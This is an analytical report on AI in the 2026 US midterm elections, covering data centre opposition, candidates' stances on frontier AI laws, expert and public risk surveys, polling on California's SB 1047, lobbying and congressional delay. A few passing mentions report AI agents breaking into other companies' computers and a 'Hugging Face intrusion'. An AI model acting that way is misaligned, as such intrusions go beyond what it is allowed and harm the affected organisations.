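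### The reasons people gave

In August 2026, a group of survey researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 adults about data centres and found that 65% opposed having them in their communities. Opponents included 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. The researchers then asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, and described the answers in Talking Points Memo (2026):

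| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

The three local reasons add up to 53%, about four times the share who cited distrust of AI, if each person was counted only once. One person who cited distrust wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to a demand for testing before release. Others in that group may simply dislike the companies.

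The 13% figure probably understates how many opponents distrust AI. People asked about a data center will naturally talk about water and noise, even if they also worry about the AI it runs.

### What the candidates argued about

Candidates argued over data centres, especially in Ohio. *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (Clark, 2026) describes an advertisement in which the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who went on to win the Senate seat, promised to make data centres pay the full cost of their electricity. His opponent, Senator Jon Husted, pointed to Brown's past support for data centres and introduced a bill meant to protect other customers from the cost of supplying them with power. The House had passed a bill on the subject by 417 to 3, but Senate Democrats blocked a motion to take it up, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "a fraud".

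In the race for Ohio governor, the Democrat Amy Acton wanted to pause new data centres until they met conditions on energy, the environment and community agreement. Her Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, opposed property tax breaks for data centres and wanted them to supply their own energy. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott said the state would stop issuing permits. Gina Hinojosa, who beat him, called that a pause "in name only" and promised a moratorium, as Nazzaro and Frazin report.

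These candidates named particular measures, gave reasons and answered each other. The advertising was on a similar scale. AdImpact, which tracks campaign advertisements, estimated that about $173 million had been spent on election advertising about data centres, almost all of it negative. But the argument was mostly about who should pay for electricity and who should decide what gets built.

### Frontier safety laws in the campaigns

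Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned more directly on frontier safety than any other candidate. In his run for the US House, he called for mandatory reporting, independent safety tests for frontier models and plans for an AI emergency that might include a kill switch. In June he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35% with most votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

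Bores's defeat isn't good evidence that voters rejected those rules. Lasher started as the favourite, with endorsements from the retiring congressman and Governor Hochul, and said after winning that he wouldn't take instructions from AI companies. Even in this race, much of the argument was about subjects other than AI rules. An industry-funded group ran advertisements attacking Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir and for taking donations from its employees. The advertisements didn't explain what an independent safety test was. Bores has since helped found a group that will campaign on AI safety before the 2028 presidential primaries.

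Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's former House seat in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* (2025) predicted that AI would "loom large" in both his race and Bores's, whether or not the public noticed. But Israel became a central topic in Wiener's race, according to The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms*. In his victory statement, reported in KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*, he listed AI regulation last among his aims, after healthcare, clean energy, transit, science and immigrants. His win doesn't show that San Francisco chose him for his work on frontier AI safety legislation.

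Manny Rutinel, who won a House seat in Colorado, made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). The Colorado law he helped write in 2024 dealt with AI in decisions such as hiring, not with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

Other winners spoke about AI in more general terms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the debate went beyond data centres to inequality and broad dangers to society. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology billionaires of building bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. Ben McAdams of Utah called for "federal guardrails". Valerie Foushee of North Carolina was more specific, promising to regulate chatbots and demand transparency and technical standards, but this still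 leaves open what a frontier developer would have to do. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, came closer to a definite rule with a bill she had introduced in Congress on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

A few candidates therefore had detailed plans, and many more said that AI was dangerous or needed limits. But in the races that got national attention, no two opponents both told voters what they thought of a particular frontier law, though some may have done so in other races. Researchers could check this by counting the campaign advertisements and debates that mentioned audits, licensing, liability or incident reports, as AdImpact has done for data centres.

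### A local issue or a stand-in for AI

Some observers think voters who opposed data centres were really objecting to AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told The Hill that data centres represent people's fear of being replaced by AI, as well as rising energy prices. Most people can vote on whether a data centre is built but can't see a model being trained or vote on its release. By November 2025, Democrats had done well in state elections by campaigning on power bills. Weigel (2025) wrote that month, in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that candidates had found more hostility to AI than was first apparent.

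CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) partly supports this view. Voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. But either attitude could lead to the other, since people who fear AI have little reason to put up with a data centre's noise, and people angry about the noise may come to dislike AI. Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to oppose data centres and to call AI very important to their vote, so party loyalty may explain part of the link.

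The argument that opposition to data centres is a local issue, separate from AI governance, relies on opponents' own statements. Grove City's measure mentions data centres only once, in a list of examples of heavy industry, according to WVXU's *From Trenton to Grove City, data centers are on Ohio ballots* (2026). Its organisers deliberately avoided singling them out. Jessica Baker, who campaigned for the Ohio bans, told CNA that many residents would object even if a data centre generated its own power, because parents feared that the pollution would give their children asthma. Clark warns against confusing the dispute over data centres with the dispute over how to govern AI.

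The election results alone can't show how much data centres influenced voters. In New Jersey's 2nd congressional district, the Republican Jeff Van Drew lost by three points after winning by 17 in 2024. A large data centre was under construction there, and his opponent criticised him for having supported it (The New Republic, *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*). But Republicans also lost seats in places with no such dispute. To estimate the data centre's effect, researchers would need to compare the 20-point swing with the swing in similar districts without one.

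In the August national survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. This correlation doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology group Chamber of Progress, called attempts to describe this as an AI election "wish-casting" and said the election was about Trump and the economy.

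Local concerns probably explain more of the opposition, because they match most of the reasons people gave and the rules they voted for. Distrust of AI seems to add to it. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that half of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, and they may give less weight to a developer's promises of jobs. Pollsters could measure how much distrust adds by describing the same building, with the same noise and demand for power and water, to two random groups and telling only one group that it was for AI. Any difference in opposition would come from attitudes to AI.

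Some members of Congress have already drawn conclusions from the results. Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the House version of the superintelligence ban, called them an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". He may be right about the public mood, but a vote to keep a data centre out of Sunbury doesn't show support for banning superintelligence.

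## Expert concern, public concern and knowledge of the proposals

During the midterm campaigns, candidates said a great deal about data centres but very little about audits or licences. Surveys mostly contradict the common explanation for this, that experts worry about the dangers of AI and the public doesn't. On several questions the public is more worried than experts, and most American voters were already worried in 2023. There is much less evidence that voters know which laws legislators have proposed.

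### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its latest survey, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old.

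One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% in the 2023 survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose only from 16.2% in 2023 (quoted in Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. Across the three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% of researchers gave an answer of at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%.

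AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the level of concern it measured. Some of those researchers are among the most alarmed, but people who think AI is very dangerous may also avoid working at those companies. A separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. Learning about those ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them.

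For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the panel estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

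If companies and governments carried on as they were, the panel's average estimate was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or cyberattack. With practical safeguards in place, the average estimate still exceeded 10% for five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, as well as unemployment and environmental harm.

These estimates are higher than those of AI Impacts and cover a much shorter period, but a catastrophe in the Delphi study can be far milder than extinction. American government agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths would be valued at $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who saw a 15% chance of a $100 billion loss might therefore think a million deaths very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not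 be equivalent. People willing to spend three rounds rating AI risks may also be more worried than the rest of their field.

Even so, the panel's lower financial threshold is a hundred times the $1 billion of damage in California's SB 53 definition of catastrophic risk. Many of these experts evidently think disasters well above the SB 53 level are a realistic possibility by 2030.

### Where the public is more worried

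Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most direct comparison of the two groups. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and weighted their answers to represent the country. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 US-based experts who were authors or presenters at AI conferences. It didn't weight the experts' answers, so they represent only the experts who replied.

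| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit them personally | 43% | 15% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
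| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |

The public was much more worried than the experts about work and relationships, while the experts were slightly more worried about false information. Although the experts were more optimistic, most of them, like the public, were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

Pew Research Center didn't include extinction among the specific worries it compared, but more recent polls have asked about it. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,506 adults that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of the 3,526 registered voters said AI could get out of control and threaten humankind's future, Reuters reported.

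That 62% is a share of people, while the researchers' 10% is a probability, so the two figures aren't comparable. A researcher who put the chance of disaster at 10% could easily agree that AI "could" threaten humankind.

In a Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the AI Impacts survey, 26% of researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25% or more, so at most 26% can have thought it more likely than not. If "likely" means a better than even chance, the public is about twice as likely as researchers to expect such an outcome. But the Yahoo survey didn't ask for a number, and many people probably use "somewhat likely" for much smaller risks.

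Even more people worry about jobs. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers and 60% for illegal immigration. AP-NORC's autumn poll found a smaller gap between concern about jobs and concern about control of AI, though respondents didn't have to choose between them. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

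### Concern since 2023

The following two polls asked Americans about AI as a threat to humanity. The first is from Axios' *Exclusive poll* and the second is from Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

| Date | Poll | Statement | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute/YouGov | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | About 75% |
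| April 2025 | UMass Amherst | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 56% |
| August 2025 | Reuters/Ipsos | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | About 62% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo News/YouGov | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| October 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |

The sharp fall in concern after 2023 and the partial recovery in the table are more likely due to differences in wording than to changes in opinion. More people will agree that something "could eventually" happen than that it "will" or is "likely" to.

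Only the two Reuters/Ipsos results are closely comparable, and they are almost the same. The Hugging Face intrusion and several public warnings from AI researchers came between them. Those events may have made people who were already worried take the danger more seriously, but a yes-or-no question can't measure that. But on another question in the same poll, the share who said the US government shouldn't use AI to choose targets for military strikes rose from 49% to 57%.

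In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from about four in ten in 2021 and 2022 to about half in 2023, and it was 51% in August 2024. The rise therefore came around the time ChatGPT became popular, well before AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers.

Polls on the speed of AI development need the same caution. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's autumn poll. The two organisations use different samples and questions, so the lower figure in autumn doesn't show that concern fell over the summer. Researchers may share some of the public's unease about speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

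### One bill and two polls

People don't seem to feel better informed about AI after a year of heavy news coverage. In March 2026, 45% of adults said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). These figures are people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI in general.

Pollsters usually describe a bill and then ask for an opinion, so good figures on how many people had already heard of it are hard to find. Two polls on California's vetoed SB 1047 show how much the answers depend on the description.

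The polling firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely voters online from 9 to 12 August 2024. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full questionnaire. The firm asked how much people had heard about AI, and 87% said "a lot" or "some", but it didn't ask whether they had heard of SB 1047. It told them that the bill would create "a new California state regulatory agency" to decide how companies could develop AI models, and would "require small startup companies to potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". It also told them that some people thought "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" could drive companies out of the state, "taking investment and jobs away from California". It gave no argument for the bill. Given this description, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

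A month later, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution on AI, polled 1,018 likely voters, using questions it wrote with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the main question, which described the bill as setting "new requirements for developers of large AI models", including safety protocols and audits. The question also mentioned a new state board and the Attorney General's power to sue. According to the question, opponents feared "centralization of power within the AI industry" and harm to open-source AI, while supporters thought powerful models "may be used for dangerous purposes", such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons, and wanted the state to make sure developers were "taking safety precautions". This time 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed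 it.

Support minus opposition was 55 points higher in the second poll (+37) than in the first (−18). Wording probably explains most of the gap, but perhaps not all, because the polls took place a month apart and the first offered "neutral" as an answer, which 26% chose. A pollster could isolate the effect of wording by randomly giving each question to half of the same sample.

The second question was fairer because it gave both sides' arguments and a critic of the bill helped to write it. It still left out the warning about jobs and ended with the supporters' case. The first question was misleading about who would pay. SB 1047 capped its fines at a share of training costs, so a company could face a first fine of $20 million only if its model cost at least $200 million to train, which is more than most small start-ups spend. Denise Davis, speaking for the California Chamber of Commerce, told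 The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties.

Even in the second poll, opinions shifted as people learned more. After a longer list of arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters, and after hearing which public figures were on each side, 48% did. These questions differ from the first, so the 48% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 62%, but people who knew the bill well would probably have changed their answers less. Polls that described the bill differently also found different levels of support, with 59% in the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) and 77% in the *California Likely Voter Survey*.

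Confusion about SB 1047 extended beyond voters. People described the bill as everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) argues that apparent misreadings of the text influenced its last amendments. Legislators for and against the bill could each have cited one of the two polls to claim public support, so it is safer to conclude that most Californians had no settled view of it.

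### Why concern hasn't become argument

News coverage is one possible reason. For most of the two years before summer 2026, attention went mainly to AI's economic promise and risks, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Attention then shifted to catastrophe. In September, Jacob Coxon warned as he resigned from Anthropic that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

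Two of the three summary points in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) concern the danger, and the third says that policymakers are racing to impose guardrails. A reader would learn much more about how AI might kill people than about what an auditor would check. One article can't represent the whole press, so researchers would need to count how often ordinary news stories explain a specific provision to know whether it is typical. Many of the detailed accounts of these bills come from law firms and specialist publications, which few voters read.

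The proposals are also technical. A voter has to know what a training operation is to understand a compute threshold, and what a safety framework is to see why a company might want a vague one. Technical difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Ohio's voters coped with technical limits on data centres. However, a data centre is much easier to see than a safety test.

Disagreement among experts may also put people off. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired each optimistic conclusion about extinction with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs.

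The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what would cause what. They rarely disagreed about current facts, so a listener usually can't look up which side is right. Yann LeCun, for example, argued that people's own AI assistants would block manipulation by hostile AI, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. Roman Yampolskiy argued that permanently controlling a superintelligence would require complex software that never had a bug.

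These experts were guests on one podcast and may be more opinionated than most. It also isn't clear that disagreement among experts reduces public debate, since people usually argue more when the answer is in dispute. People who disagree about extinction can still support the same rule. An optimist and a pessimist could both want companies to report loss of control, because the reports would help show which of them was right.

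Distrust of politicians may be another reason people don't follow the details, since someone who expects Congress to fail has little reason to compare two bills. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of voters said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans. This seems to conflict with the AP-NORC result, but the Fox News figures leave almost no room for people who trusted neither party. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023. None of these polls tested whether distrustful people knew less, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

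Agreement between the parties' voters may have had a similar effect, because candidates gain little from arguing about something both sides want. In the April 2025 poll by Eichen and colleagues, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation of AI, and party made no significant difference once other characteristics were taken into account. The gap may be growing, since 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, although the wording was different. If it is, candidates will have more reason to argue about AI rules, and voters may learn more about them.

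Governments have also done little to encourage the public to take part. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines three public consultations on AI. Australia received 510 responses, or about 19 per million people. The United States received 326 and Colombia 73, which is between one and two per million people in each country.

The 2024 American consultation was about whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models, a central question for frontier AI. Individuals sent 74% of the responses, compared with 36% of the published responses in Australia. In Colombia, academics dominated the responses. Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the governments had publicised its consultation widely or given people enough information to respond. The governments also did little to show how they had used the responses. Most people probably never heard of the consultations,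 so low turnout isn't good evidence that they had nothing to say.

### What headlines and public events change

Some critics think talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. If they are right, such talk could also weaken debate about rules for those harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024.

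Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms or five about benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated several possible outcomes. People who had read about extinction rated AI's capability of causing it about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently become less worried about present harms, which people in all the groups thought were more likely than extinction.

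One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment didn't reproduce it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a different approach, finding that attention to present harms held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased.

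Reading a few headlines once is very different from following months of coverage. Legislatures also have limited time, so a hearing on extinction could displace one on hiring software even if voters are still just as concerned about hiring. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle the effect on institutions, funding and regulators.

Longer discussion may have a larger effect. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares gave a short talk arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction, Kestin questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

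The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. As in the AI Impacts survey, the median overstates the change, here because people had to choose among seven broad ranges. The 15 people who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most, with nine raising them and none lowering them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

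The study provides little evidence about the wider public. The respondents were an unusual group who had come to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their average estimate was already about three times that of AI researchers. Kestin and Soares had also told them to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. The study had no comparison group, and without a later survey, nobody knows whether the changes lasted. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study.

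The survey's questions covered the danger and whether reducing it should be a global priority, but not any law, so the event also didn't test knowledge of the proposals. Someone could leave much more frightened and still not know whether to support an audit, a licence or a ban.

A citizens' panel could test this better. Organisers would choose people at random, give them several days with advocates and critics of specific bills, and ask them the same factual and policy questions before and after. A second random group would answer the questions without attending. If panel members learned what the bills would do but still disagreed about them, that would suggest the public lacks information more than interest. If they soon forgot the details, better news coverage and consultations might not help much.

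## Why legislatures have been slow to act

By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress and the British Parliament had not. People blame the delay on the number of politicians who can block a law, lack of expertise, uncertain evidence, fear of losing to China, industry money, opposition from the White House or the low priority voters give the issue. A factor can't be enough on its own to stop a law if a place that faced it passed one.

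| Legislature | Who must agree to a law | Technical body | Government's position | Frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Both chambers and the president, normally with 60 of 100 senators | A small federal centre | Biden asked for legislation; Trump has mostly opposed it | None |
| British Parliament | In practice, the government and its majority in the House of Commons | AISI, with about eight times the American centre's budget | Labour promised a law in 2024, then delayed it | None |
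| European Union | The Commission, the European Parliament and most member states | The AI Office, created in 2024 | The Commission proposed the AI Act | 2024 |
| California | Both chambers and the governor | A temporary group of experts | Newsom vetoed one bill and signed another | 2025 |

These places differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove what causes delay, but it can rule out some simple explanations.

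### The route through Congress

Congress has many veto points, which are stages at which someone can stop a bill. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have met more of them than most bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft ran to 269 pages and covered research funding, cybersecurity, school lessons, teacher training and jobs as well as safety rules for the largest models. As a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees.

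Each committee can rewrite its part of a bill or never get round to it. Suppose each of the eight had an 80% chance of approving its part in time, and they decided independently. The chance that all eight would do so is:

0.8^8 ≈ 17%

Obernolte and Trahan therefore put most of the draft into 11 smaller bills and the main safety rules into the FRONTIER Act. The 11 bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. By 17 September, none had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Splitting the draft let the easier parts advance, but it separated the safety rules from popular measures, such as teacher training, that might have won them votes. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped to get a hearing in November and then recombine the bills for a vote in December.

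Passing a law was harder because the House was about to recess until after the elections. Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had said a few days earlier that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, according to WLRN. By the time members returned, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and Obernolte hadn't agreed to her changes. On 4 December AP reported that lawmakers still disagreed about preemption and about whether the Senate needed a new AI committee, so a vote that month looked very unlikely.

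Senator John Hickenlooper had proposed a new committee to bring the Senate's work on AI together. Senator Chris Van Hollen preferred a joint panel of both chambers, which would develop broad proposals while existing committees continued with bills they could pass sooner (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Some of the Democrats who will lead House committees from January were also lobbying against a new panel to protect their own jurisdictions (Lau and colleagues). Unless a new committee could send bills to the floor itself, it would add another stage where they could stall instead of saving time.

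The election removed some obstacles, but Democrats will still have only 56 senators, four short of the 60 they need to end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

Committees can delay a bill only as long as party leaders let them. On 1 December the House gave final approval to a bill that speeds up permits for energy projects. According to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026), the campaign group Our Revolution, which opposed the bill, complained that it had gone through the Senate without the usual hearings or committee reports.

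Veto points don't fully explain what the other legislatures have done either. Britain has no frontier AI law, although a government with a Commons majority can pass almost any law it wants. The EU passed the AI Act even though it needed the agreement of the Commission, the European Parliament and at least 15 of 27 member states. Those veto points slowed the Act, which took more than three years, and gave France, Germany and Italy a chance to weaken it.

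### Expertise and the White House

Lack of expertise explains very little of the delay. Britain has probably the strongest government testing institute in the world but no law on advanced AI, while the EU wrote its rules before its AI Office had any evaluators. California brought in outside experts for a few months. In Congress, Obernolte, a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, still couldn't get his bill to the floor. Expertise matters more for the quality of a law. More of it might have prevented some drafting mistakes in the FRONTIER Act, such as its misprinted compute threshold.

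White House opposition is a better explanation, at least in the United States since 2025. Trump can veto a federal bill, and a letter from his officials helped stop Utah's bill. But the governors of New York and Illinois signed their laws anyway. Even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, doesn't seem to have suffered for it. He later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, Broadband Breakfast reports, and plans to bring the bill back.

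Trump's presidency also doesn't explain why Congress failed to act in 2023 and 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Biden asked for legislation, and a bipartisan Senate group led by Chuck Schumer spent months consulting technology leaders and others. The group's 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards, but no major law on AI safety followed. In November 2026, Senator Hickenlooper said "there's a perception that we haven't done anything," according to WFTV.

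Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats could align their proposals with the framework that the White House sent Congress in March 2026. That might avoid a veto, but the framework's main aims, as AP lists them, are protecting children, limiting electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI. A bill that kept to those aims could become law without requiring frontier developers to do anything about catastrophic risk.

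### The race with China

Liccardo says the argument he hears against safety rules is competition with China. If rules slow American developers but not Chinese ones, China could build the most powerful systems first and gain a military and economic advantage. American rules would then have made the world less safe, because they would not apply to the leading developers.

The argument is stronger against some rules than others. If the government takes 30 days to test each model before release, the developer loses a month of sales but not necessarily a month of research, because it can train its next model in the meantime. A ban on training, by contrast, shortens the American lead by a month for every month it lasts. Incident reporting takes some staff time and hardly affects the race. Rules that protect model weights from theft may even help the United States stay ahead.

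Chinese developers are regulated too. Since 2023, China has required many companies to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering chatbots to the public. Those rules mainly concern political content, so they do little to ease the worry that China will take more risks with dangerous capabilities.

California is home to several of the companies in this race and still passed a law, which suggests that fear of China isn't enough to stop modest legislation. That fear is a much more serious obstacle to a pause or a ban. Liccardo plans to respond with a bill that would let American laboratories, universities and think tanks work with Chinese ones on shared safety tests and ways of verifying them.

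### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Since the start of 2024 they have spent about $37 million. The quarterly total is uncertain because the amounts in the companies' filings, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), add up to only $5.79 million ($2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI). Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

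These totals don't show what the companies asked for. Anthropic's filing lists subjects including child safety, chip exports and electricity costs. OpenAI discussed safety oversight and protection from antitrust law for competitors that share information. Anthropic has also lobbied for some rules and funded a political group that supports them, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI oversimplified when he told POGO that all the money was "on the side of no regulation".

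Lobbyists have had mixed results. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, who championed it, says Nvidia spent $5 million fighting it (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). But the industry also wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 to 1. In May 2026 the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

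### Campaign money and what it bought

The companies and their investors also spent money on elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on an election but can't coordinate with the candidates they support. One super PAC, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards.

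Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. A tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million, but it covers only races for Congress. The table shows some of the larger or more revealing races, with figures from Stan, NDTV Profit, Miller and colleagues, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

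| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House, New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| Senate, South Carolina | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| House, San Francisco | Public First: $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
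| House, North Carolina, Democratic primary | Public First: over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| House, Montana | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| Governor, Florida | Leading the Future: over $2 million for Byron Donalds | Donalds won |

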